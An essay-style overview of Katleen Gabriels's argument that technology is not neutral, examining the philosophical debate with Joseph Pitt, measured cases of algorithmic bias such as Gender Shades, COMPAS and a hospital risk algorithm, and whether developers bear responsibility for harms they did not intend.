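# Katleen Gabriels on algorithmic bias, value-laden design and the responsibility of AI developers

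## Katleen Gabriels and the claim that technology is not neutral

Katleen Gabriels is a Belgian moral philosopher at Maastricht University in the Netherlands who specialises in the ethics of computing. She argues that technology is never neutral because designers build moral choices into their products. She also argues that systems trained on biased data become biased, and that developers are responsible for the results even when they meant no harm. As a remedy, she proposes ethics by design, which means raising ethical questions while engineers are still developing a product.

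Gabriels trained in the humanities. Her staff page, Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels (K.)*, lists degrees in Germanic philology from Leuven and in moral sciences from Ghent, then a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in 2014. For the doctorate she studied Second Life, an online virtual world. She recalled in *Rules for robots*, a Maastricht University profile from about 2020, that users developed a morality there that was not inherent in the virtual world. Her first book, *Onlife* (2016, in Dutch), is about how digitalisation shapes people's lives. She was an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, where all students had to take ethics courses, from April 2017 to the end of 2018, and has worked at Maastricht since 2019.

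In 2018–2019 she also held the Willy Calewaert Chair, awarded by the VUB's engineering faculty, which required her to lecture to future engineers and produce a publication. Gabriels explained in Innovation Origins' *It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI* (2019) that she expanded the lectures into a book for everyone, not just engineers. *Regels voor robots* ("Rules for robots") appeared in 2019 and its English version, *Conscientious AI*, in 2020. The book does not offer a list of commandments, because Gabriels thinks moral rules depend too much on context for a checklist to work. The publisher's summary of *Conscientious AI* recommends it as an introductory textbook for undergraduates.

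### Algorithms, training data and bias

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into an output. A programmer can write every step by hand, as in a routine that puts names in alphabetical order. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies a large set of examples, the training data, and the system derives its behaviour from them. A spam filter of this kind is trained on thousands of messages that people have sorted into wanted and unwanted. Nobody writes the final rule for telling them apart, but people choose the examples, the labels and the measure of success.

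Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people that unfairly disadvantages some of them. A single mistake doesn't count, and neither does a fair difference, such as a program sending cervical screening reminders only to people who have a cervix. Calling a system biased therefore requires a moral judgement as well as a measurement. "Developer" here means anyone who designs, trains or builds a system, though Gabriels often says "designer" or "engineer".

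### Three claims under one slogan

According to *Episode 1*, Maastricht University's summary of a podcast interview with Gabriels, both *Regels voor robots* and *Conscientious AI* argue that technology is not neutral. In her interviews, she uses the phrase to make at least three different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Part of Gabriels's claim is that design steers what people do. The way an engineer designs a technology influences how people can use it, she told Melanie Feldman (2017) in *Algorithms are neither neutral nor value-free*. Her favourite example is Tony Fadell, a former Apple engineer who worked on the iPod and the iPhone. In the Maastricht profile, she recounts how Fadell watched his children constantly check their phones at dinner and realised that his team had designed the products for people like themselves, who were in their twenties, single and childless.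 They had never considered a family at a table. *Ethnographic experiential futures* (Near Future Laboratory, 2017) also mentions Fadell's regrets, following a panel at the Design Museum in London. His recollection shows that the team designed for an imagined user and that nobody had checked whether the real users resembled him, though one engineer's account cannot show how much the phone changed family meals.

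Unlike the oversight by Fadell's team, what Gabriels calls "distraction by design" is deliberate. Her examples in the profile are autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, so only stopping takes effort. Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have paused. A notification calls back someone who had already put the phone away. These features change what happens when the user does nothing, though the user can still choose. Asked whether people in the industry really sit around a desk working out how to capture attention, Gabriels answered, "It's literally that." In Innovation Origins' *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019), she tied the practice to advertising revenue, saying that users give their data, time and attention in exchange for a free platform.

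Gabriels also said in the same interview that designers make moral choices as well as functional ones. Her example was a public-toilet soap dispenser whose sensor did not respond to dark skin. Decisions that seem purely technical, such as what the sensor should detect and whose hands to test it on, can leave a person with dark skin without soap. She compared this to car safety, where she said the first crash-test dummy modelled on an average European woman dates only from 2014.

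The last claim applies only to systems that learn from data. "Just because it's technology, doesn't mean it's value-neutral," Gabriels said in the Maastricht profile, and explained that a biased data set makes a biased algorithm. In such cases the bias comes from society, and the developer may never have chosen or even noticed it. Her explanation is too strong as a universal rule, because developers can sometimes correct for a skewed data set. It is also incomplete, because a system can discriminate for other reasons.

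### From a moral choice to a value-laden object

Gabriels does not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it in six steps:

1. Every artefact could have been different, so somebody chose its features.
2. Those features make some actions easier than others, and serve some people better than others.
3. Which actions become easier, and for whom, matters morally.
4. So whoever chooses the features makes a moral choice, knowingly or not.
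5. The features go on having these effects once the artefact is in use, whatever a particular user intends.
6. So the artefact itself favours some values over others.

The first premise is hard to deny. Carissa Véliz (2026) makes the same point about digital devices in *The eye in your pocket*: people create artefacts for purposes and could have designed them differently. Step 2 is empirical and has to be settled case by case. The last step, which infers a fact about the artefact from a fact about its maker, is the contested one.

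Those who reject that move hold the value-neutrality thesis, which says that artefacts carry no values and only their uses can be good or bad. A knife can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Boaz Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) that philosophers of technology widely reject the thesis, but that it remains common among the public and developers. The mathematician Hannah Fry, quoted in Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023), extends it to algorithms, writing that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Her example is GPS, which engineers invented to launch nuclear missiles and which now helps to deliver pizzas.

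Joseph Pitt, the American philosopher who has argued for the thesis most fully, took the title of a 2014 paper from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". As Miller reconstructs the argument, an artefact can contain a value in a non-trivial sense only if someone can identify the value in it empirically, and nobody can. Pitt's test case is a set of bridges on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses allegedly built low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. (Historians dispute the story, and both sides use it mainly as an illustration.) The blueprint of such a bridge gives numbers for the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either number as a racist value. The finished bridge consists of stone and pavement, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh.

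Pitt also argues, as a fallback, that all human decisions involve values, including engineering decisions. If "value-laden" means only that values went into making a technology, the claim is true but trivial. This point is more awkward for Gabriels because it lets Pitt accept the first four steps and still reject the sixth.

### Replies to Pitt

In *Can technology embody values?*, Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel (2014) use the example of sea dikes to argue that technology can embody values. A knife's function, cutting, is easy to separate from the good or bad ends it serves, but a dike's function, protecting people from flooding, is hard to distinguish from the value of safety. They hold that an artefact embodies a value when its makers designed it for that value and its use actually promotes it.

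Miller disputes both of Pitt's premises. He argues that values can be present without anyone noticing them, and often work better that way. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by don't notice that purpose. Investigators can still find such values by asking what reason there could be for a feature. Miller's test requires that the function be value-laden, that the artefact need certain physical features to perform it well, and that those features have no other reasonable justification.

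Miller responds to the charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast the decisions behind them. A low bridge keeps turning buses away even after public opinion has moved against the people who built it. The New York subway could have been accessible to disabled passengers from the start, but making it accessible now would mean digging much of it up. This supports step 5 well, though software seems a weaker case, since a company can switch autoplay off overnight. Miller answers that organisations come to depend on old code that nobody fully understands any more. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that ran on 8-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal.

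Heyndels also rejects neutrality but thinks that Miller's first reply fails, and on this he seems right. Pitt asks only that somebody could identify the value, which is possible even if people rarely notice it. Heyndels thinks Pitt makes a more basic mistake: he searches for values among weights and colours because he treats a bridge as a merely physical object. A full description of an artefact, Heyndels argues, must include what it is for. A hammer can be a bad hammer, for example, but a purely physical description cannot express this. Historians and sociologists establish the functions of things by ordinary empirical research, and can then judge the values in them.

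These accounts cover only some of the cases Gabriels needs. Distraction by design fits the account of Kroes and van de Poel well enough, if companies design these features to hold attention and the features succeed. It fits Miller's test less well, because autoplay also saves a tap for viewers who want the next episode, which is a reasonable justification. The soap dispenser fits neither, because nobody designed it to fail for people with dark skin, yet Gabriels cares most about cases of this kind. For them she needs something like Heyndels's further argument that an artefact can go against fairness through a harmful function that nobody intended. She could also draw on Michael Klenk's *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2020), which drops the appeal to designers' intentions and looks instead at affordances, the actions an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances.

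Guns show both the appeal and the difficulty of that approach. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller is wary of resting the case on how carrying a gun feels. He carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. The American writer Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, recalled feeling like a superhero and knowing that sooner or later he would fire it. But a claim about likelihood can hold even if people react differently. Andrew Feenberg's *On Guns and other Devices* applies the claim to whole societies, arguing that one where guns circulate freely is a different place from one that controls them strictly. Autoplay should likewise be judged by how much watching it adds across all viewers, not by whether one viewer switches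 it off. Gabriels gives no figure for this in her interviews.

### Where the dispute stands

Pitt still has supporters. In *The Ethics of Technology*, Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) compare his 2023 restatement with an argument by David Morrow that is close to Gabriels's, and they side with Pitt. Morrow reasons that people respond to incentives, that technologies change incentives by making some things easier and others harder, and that the resulting behaviour can have good or bad effects no user intended. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi think this shows that design influences conduct, but not that values reside in the artefact. They also argue that a focus on designers hides the duties of users and institutions.

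Their first criticism succeeds against step 6. The second barely weakens Gabriels's position, since she told Innovation Origins in 2019 that users also bear responsibility, though they lack the designer's power to guide people. Even if Pitt is right that only people have values, step 4 stands, because designers are people. Gabriels could therefore give up the claim that "technology is not neutral" and keep nearly everything she wants to tell engineers about their work.

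Automated systems further challenge Pitt's view. A gun does nothing until someone decides to fire it, but a program that screens job applications can reject a candidate without any user deciding about that candidate. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) note that much of the case against neutrality has dealt with things like bridges and razors. They argue that artificial agents that make decisions autonomously are a stronger challenge to neutrality.

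The claim that technology is never neutral is weakest when applied to the theorems of computer science, although Gabriels's examples are products that people use, not theorems. One such theorem, on the halting problem, shows that no general procedure can tell whether any given program will ever stop. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) disputes the view that such results are ethically empty. It cites differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting individuals in a data set that was motivated by an ethical concern, and proofs about what fair algorithms can and cannot achieve. It argues that teaching theory as though it had no contact with this research is itself a choice. Similarly, *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) holds that any definition of intelligence carries assumptions about which abilities are desirable. Both arguments show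 that values guide what researchers study and teach, but not that the halting theorem favours anybody.

### If it is true of everything

The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that every product is value-laden, and in an essay for OEB Insights he finds values even in the choice between chopsticks and forks. But a description that fits both a fork and a racist soap dispenser doesn't help anyone decide which of the two to redesign. *Beyond the means?* (2025) makes a related complaint against Verbeek and the American philosopher Don Ihde, arguing that their close studies of particular technologies end up undermining their own normative aims. Heyndels avoids the problem by making a narrower claim. The neutrality thesis holds that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a critic can refute it with a single counterexample and still accept that many other artefacts are neutral. Gabriels's wording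 is broader. She told Innovation Origins that "a design is not neutral", and the publisher's summary of her book extends this to "every product made by humans", a claim that none of the replies to Pitt establishes.

The objection is sound, but it weakens her position less than it might seem to, because she does not offer non-neutrality as a way of ranking designs. "Don't come to us for the truth!" she warned in the Maastricht profile; ethicists can teach people how to reflect together. Her claim means that designers cannot use neutrality as an excuse to avoid responsibility. Floridi, in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024), describes the neutrality thesis as a failed attempt to shift all responsibility from designers and producers onto users, one that also hides the trade-offs in a design. Miller gives a grim example of where the excuse can lead. Albert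 Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, admitted that he had exploited "the technician's often blind devotion to his task" and traced the technicians' lack of scruple to the apparent moral neutrality of technology.

If technology is not neutral, an engineering student in Eindhoven or Brussels should ask before release whom a product will serve and whom the team has tested it on, because these questions concern the quality of the work. Deciding whether a particular design is bad also requires identifying which people it disadvantages and measuring by how much.

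## How training data and measurement choices lead to discrimination

Gabriels says that systems that learn from examples discriminate because a biased data set makes a biased algorithm. In the Maastricht University profile, she illustrates this with two Google image searches. "Three white teenagers" brought up page after page of sugary stock photos, while "three black teenagers" brought up mugshots. This could happen without anyone at Google intending it, because a search engine that ranks pictures by the text around them and by what people click on will reproduce existing associations. The example doesn't show where the association came from, and each possible source would need a different fix. News sites may have published more mugshots of Black teenagers, photo agencies may have stocked fewer ordinary pictures of them, or users may have clicked on the mugshots more often.

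Her other cases have higher stakes. In 2017 she told Feldman that algorithms already scanned applicants' CVs and influenced court cases, and she mentioned racist profiling in software that tries to predict crime. Her 2020 Innovation Origins column, *Facial recognition as the Manhattan Project of our time*, reports American mathematicians' criticism that developers often train predictive policing and facial recognition on biased data. She gives no figures in these texts. Other researchers have measured several of the cases and found that discrimination enters at more points than the one step she describes.

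In *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) use a 1996 classification of bias by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from reducing human qualities to numbers. Emergent bias appears after release, when the real users differ from those the designers imagined or when social values change. Gabriels's sentence about data mostly concerns preexisting bias, and Simon and colleagues report that much of the research on fair machine learning has been criticized for the same focus.

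### Missing faces and flattering averages

The best-known test of who is missing from the data is by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. In spring 2017 they tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets were of little use for comparing skin types, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin types. The error rates were:

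| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have truthfully advertised an accuracy of almost 94%. An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases for nine-tenths of its users and in 79% for the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 79% = 97%, although the error rate is 21 times as high for the smaller group. A skewed test set makes this worse. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government test set, so a program that got every one of them wrong could still have scored 95.6%.

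Skewed training data is the obvious explanation for the gaps, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm it because the companies did not disclose their training data. They addressed a rival explanation, that the African photographs were worse, by looking at the South African members alone, whose pictures were consistent in lighting and pose. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. They also cautioned that skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it may go together with facial features or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

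These results are now dated, and they concern guessing a person's gender, not recognising who someone is. The main source on recognition is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. In 2019 NIST found that false positives, in which an algorithm matches photos of two different people, often varied between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors, so NIST expected them to show smaller gaps.

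Accuracy has improved considerably since. In his slides, NIST's Patrick Grother charts one Denver company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 under the words "broad durable gains", and warns about the use of legacy algorithms. But higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily close the gaps between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025, still tracks both kinds of error by age, sex and race. The clearest recent report of shrinking gaps is Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* from May 2026, but it covers age estimation, which is a related but separate task.

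Better algorithms also don't prevent careless use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to false matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. The software had misidentified her, but anyone who compared her with the footage could have seen the mistake.

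### Labels and proxies

A data set that includes everybody can still mislead, because people have to label the examples. In *On Biased Humans and Algorithms*, Raicu retells a case from Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*. ImageNet, a collection of pictures used to train many image-recognition systems, sorted photos of people into more than 2,800 subcategories, including "failure", "hypocrite" and "unskilled person". Its maintainers removed 1,593 of these after an art project drew attention to them in 2019. More photographs, or more varied ones, would not have solved the problem, because a photograph cannot show that somebody is a hypocrite.

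A similar problem is harder to see in CV screening. Suppose a company trains a program on past applications, each labelled by whether the applicant got the job. The labels record whom managers chose, which may differ from who would have done the work well. If those managers passed over qualified women, a program that copies their decisions perfectly will do the same. Deleting the applicant's sex from the form may not fix this, because a career break or the name of a school can provide much of the same information.

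"Hired" is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of a proxy in use. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues had access, rare for outsiders, to one such algorithm's inputs, its scores, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

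The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for extra help. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the developers had chosen to predict what a patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That holds in general, but American health care spends less on Black patients with the same needs, because they have less access to care. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

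The developers mistakenly used the cost of patients' care to judge who needed it. Someone checking the program's predictions against actual costs could easily have missed the resulting bias, since the bills were real and cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy.

### When predictions feed the data

Arrests are also used as a proxy, in this case for crime, but they depend on where the police go. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared the drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white and poorer residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was roughly even across Oakland.

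They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for policing at about twice the rate of white residents, though estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. PredPol's founders described the method as race-neutral because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. But where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, place is closely correlated with race.

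In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted difference between targeted and other areas kept growing because the new data partly reflected where the algorithm had already sent officers. They concluded that the software was "predicting future policing, not future crime".

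Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. PredPol did not predict drug crime, but she and Isaac chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. Another objection was that the estimates place drug use at home, although people don't always take drugs there. Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that the feedback result does not depend on the estimates.

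That last reply is right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on an assumed 20%. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had given to police. In field experiments in Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithmic patrols and the control condition. This comparison can show whether the software makes existing policing more skewed, but not whether that policing was fair. Lum and Isaac therefore show that a feedback loop can arise from ordinary police data, but its strength in a real city still has to be measured.

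### Two meanings of a fair risk score

Risk scores in court raise a problem that better records would not remove. COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked what happened to 7,214 defendants over two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk and a new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

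Northpointe replied that the program was fair because a high score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support that claim about the scores, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged reoffended. The two sides accepted the same numbers but disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why COMPAS could not have satisfied both. For any group and any cut-off,

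FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system fails to flag;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the system flags anyway.

The formula is just arithmetic, as an example with round numbers shows. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both.

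| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (p = 0.5 and 0.3) | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the system flags | 300 | 180 |
| All the people it flags | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

People who are flagged are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the system flags the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. If the base rates of reoffending differ, no system can remove this gap while keeping the other two quantities equal, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These figures are approximate because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a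 mistake in how ProPublica had built its two-year samples, but the argument depends only on the rates being different.

A developer therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. A judge may want a score to mean the same for every defendant, which favours an equal PPV, but a defendant who would not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping the PPV equal would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, and some of the resulting harm would fall on their future victims. Using a different cut-off for each race could equalise both error rates, but then two people with the same score could get different labels because of their race. Chouldechova thinks that giving up an equal PPV may sometimes be best.

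The right error measure also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. In court, someone may lose their liberty because of a false positive. At Obermeyer's hospital, a high score brought extra nursing, so the algorithm wronged the patients it failed to flag. Data alone cannot determine how to weigh these errors against each other. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Simon and colleagues cite a count of more than twenty definitions of it in recent AI research. This supports Gabriels's view that designers make moral choices as well as functional ones. It is stronger support than her remark about biased data, because even an engineer who picks an error measure for purely technical reasons decides who will bear the errors.

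### Where "biased data, biased algorithm" is too simple

Gabriels's sentence does not hold as a general rule in either direction. Accurate data can produce unfair results. The hospital's bills were correct, and Chouldechova's formula would hold even if the courts knew about every offence. In practice they don't, since American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures Chouldechova cites. Some of the "non-reoffenders" in Broward therefore probably did reoffend, and the error rates could mislead if police catch one group more often than another. Data that starts out representative can also become skewed once patrols follow the predictions, as HRDAG notes. Raicu cites the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's structure and the objective it optimises also affect bias.

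Developers can sometimes keep biased data from producing a biased system by adjusting the data before training, changing the algorithm, or correcting its output afterwards. At the hospital, the natural first step was to predict illness instead of cost. But developers need a benchmark to correct against. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results, and Lum and Isaac had a health survey. For most crimes, no one has a representative local record to compare with police data, so a developer may know that the data is skewed without knowing by how much.

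Finding bias in a program doesn't settle whether to go back to human judgement. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical risk assessments tend to be more accurate than professionals, as well as studies of racial bias in the decisions of parole boards and judges. She argues for testing each risk score in the setting where officials will use it, rather than abandoning risk scores because of bad headlines.

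## Whether developers are responsible for harm they did not intend

In December 2019 Lucette Mascini, a journalist writing for Innovation Origins, asked Gabriels whether designers are responsible for harm they did not intend. Mascini cited a soap dispenser in a public toilet that gave no soap to people with dark skin, and asked whether this was a matter of ethics or "just plain stupidity". Gabriels agreed that nobody had done it on purpose, but called that "a bit of a weak argument". She said people who rely on it excuse themselves from the duty to take different kinds of users into account.

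### How a dispenser misses a hand

Such a dispenser shines near-infrared light downwards and releases soap when a hand reflects enough of it. In Mic's *The Reason This "Racist Soap Dispenser" Doesn't Work on Black Skin*, Richard Whitney, a vice-president at the hardware company Particle, explained that a surface that absorbs too much of the light will never trigger the sensor. The remedy is to raise the sensor's sensitivity. The device doesn't learn from examples, so Gabriels's rule that biased data makes a biased algorithm doesn't apply. People decided how much reflected light should count as a hand and whose hands to test the device on.

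It is less certain that skin colour explains the well-known videos. Mic's article describes how T.J. Fitzpatrick, a Black convention guest, tried about ten soap dispensers in an Atlanta hotel without success, while a white friend got soap. Whitney doubted that skin colour was the cause, because the two men's palms were similar in colour and Whitney himself, despite his "pasty white skin", often had to flail at automatic taps. Gabriels's interview links to a different clip, from August 2017, and IBTimes UK's *'Racist' soap dispenser called out by Facebook employee* reports similar doubts about that one.

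A small experiment supports the general claim. In *Sensitivity of Infrared Sensor Faucet on Different Skin Colours*, Ren and Heacock tested one automatic tap at a Canadian college 30 times with each of six hand-shaped cards in different skin shades. The tap responded more slowly to darker cards, and the darkest card triggered water only five times. But a printed colour that looks like skin may reflect infrared light differently, and the classmate who timed the trials knew what the study was about. Ren and Heacock also cite Hankerson and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that the industry had known of the problem since the 1990s and that manufacturers adjusted taps for darker skin in India. If so, manufacturers knew of the problem and how to fix it, which matters more for Gabriels's argument than what went wrong in one hotel.

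### From "not on purpose" to negligence

Gabriels told Mascini that designing for one type of user, and treating one's own body as the norm, is a choice with ethical consequences. Everyone uses public toilets, so a designer should expect some users to have dark skin. Part of her argument is that users lack power, since someone whose dispenser doesn't respond cannot adjust its sensitivity. She held both clients and engineers responsible.

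Mascini contrasted thoughtless designers with people who deliberately express racial hatred, and Gabriels accepted the distinction. She added that most designers work with passion and commitment and that she did not want to blame them all. She thought the problem lay partly in design teams that lacked diversity and did not think across disciplines.

The weak point in this argument is the word "choice". People who take their own body as the norm usually haven't chosen to, because the alternative never occurred to them. Gabriels needs only the weaker premise that the designer could and should have checked. This is a charge of negligence, which is only one of the things people mean by "responsible".

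Blame for deliberate harm requires that a person wanted the harm or knowingly accepted it, and by Gabriels's own concession most designers did neither. Negligence requires only that they failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula. A person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Testing a dispenser on a dozen people with different skin tones takes an afternoon. Each failure harms a user only slightly, but a faulty sensor in a busy public toilet will fail repeatedly, so skipping the test is negligent.

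Professions have testing routines because individuals overlook things. An engineer who skips a routine check is at fault for skipping it, even if the possible harm never occurred to them. One might object that it is unfair to blame designers for failing to think of something, since nobody decides what occurs to them, but here the engineer is blamed for skipping the check. If nobody taught the engineer to make that check, much of the fault lies with employers and teachers, which fits Gabriels's demand for compulsory ethics courses.

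A forward-looking duty concerns what someone must do from now on. A manufacturer that learns of the fault should repair it even if its engineers were blameless when they designed the sensor. Gabriels's argument supports this duty most firmly, because the duty depends on who has the power to fix the problem and not on anyone's state of mind.

Legal liability can differ from all of these. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software and will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, so a company can owe compensation when nobody deserves blame. But the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, and according to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A man who gets no soap would therefore have no claim under it, even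 if the designer had been careless.

Gabriels's case is limited when nobody could have foreseen the harm. If a careful designer had no reason to expect it, leaving out a precaution was not negligent, and the developer has only a duty to repair the harm. But developers should not be able to call harm unforeseeable too easily. According to Mic, Microsoft's Kinect camera was reported in 2010 not to recognise the faces of dark-skinned players. Microsoft blamed low light, but many people play video games in dim living rooms, so that condition was foreseeable.

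### Crash-test dummies and the date 2014

Gabriels dates the first crash-test dummy of an average woman to 2014, but the earliest work is older. Chang, Carlsson and colleagues (2010), in *EvaRID*, described a computer model of an average woman in a rear-end crash. A fuller paper on that model appeared in 2014, which may be where Gabriels got the date. Carlsson, Davidsson and colleagues (2021), in *Design and Evaluation of the Initial 50th Percentile Female Prototype*, describe a physical prototype that researchers used in a 2012 study. Its builders made it from a male dummy by removing two vertebrae and cutting slices out of the torso. VTI (2023), the Swedish road research institute, nevertheless presented its own SET 50F as the world's first average-sized female dummy.

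Gendered Innovations' *Inclusive Crash Test Dummies* dates the first dummy of a small woman to 1966, but describes these dummies as scaled-down men that represent only the smallest 5% of women.

Gabriels was right that whiplash is a particular danger for women. Carlsson and colleagues cite accident data in which women typically had twice the whiplash risk of men, even in similar crashes. The average male crash-test dummy is about as tall and heavy as a woman in the 90th to 95th percentile, so it represents few women well.

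Regulation and consumer tests still use the average man to represent the average adult, according to Svensson's *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (2026). In those experiments, average female and male dummies moved noticeably differently in the same two car seats at 16 km/h, so results for one could not be used for the other. A United Nations working paper from August, GlobalAutoRegs' *Evaluation for development of regulations for whiplash protection in vehicle seats* (2026), lists the average man as the only rear-impact dummy available. In May, a UN group on the subject was still asking its task forces to set priorities, according to UNECE's *Equitable Occupant Protection* (2026).

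The US Department of Transportation has released the design of a better female crash test dummy, the THOR-05F, for manufacturers to build. *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress by the US road safety agency NHTSA, shows that regulations still specify an older small female dummy. Like the older dummy, the THOR-05F represents a small woman, not an average one.

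Ignorance is a much weaker excuse here than for a new product. According to Consumer Reports' *Crash Test Bias*, researchers have known since at least the early 1980s that male and female bodies behave differently in crashes. But it is hard to say how much harm the lack of an average female dummy has done. NHTSA estimates that women in the front seats were 18.3% more likely to die than men in similar crashes in cars of model years 1960–2009, and 6.3% more likely in those of 2010–2020. Better belts and airbags seem to have closed much of the gap without such a dummy. However, these figures are for deaths, and Gabriels's example was whiplash.

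### Many hands and learning machines

Software often has no single author, just as no single engineer decided that the average man should represent everyone. When programmers, managers, manufacturers and hospitals each contribute to a disaster, each can blame the others. Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

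People can still be responsible for a harm when many others contributed to it, and each person's blame does not shrink as the number of contributors grows. If five engineers each had the chance to test a sensor on dark skin and none did, all five were careless. The problem is harder when each contribution is harmless and only the combination does damage. Gabriels's argument about individual designers is not enough to settle that case. Somebody must have the job of checking the whole system, and a company that gives nobody that job is itself negligent.

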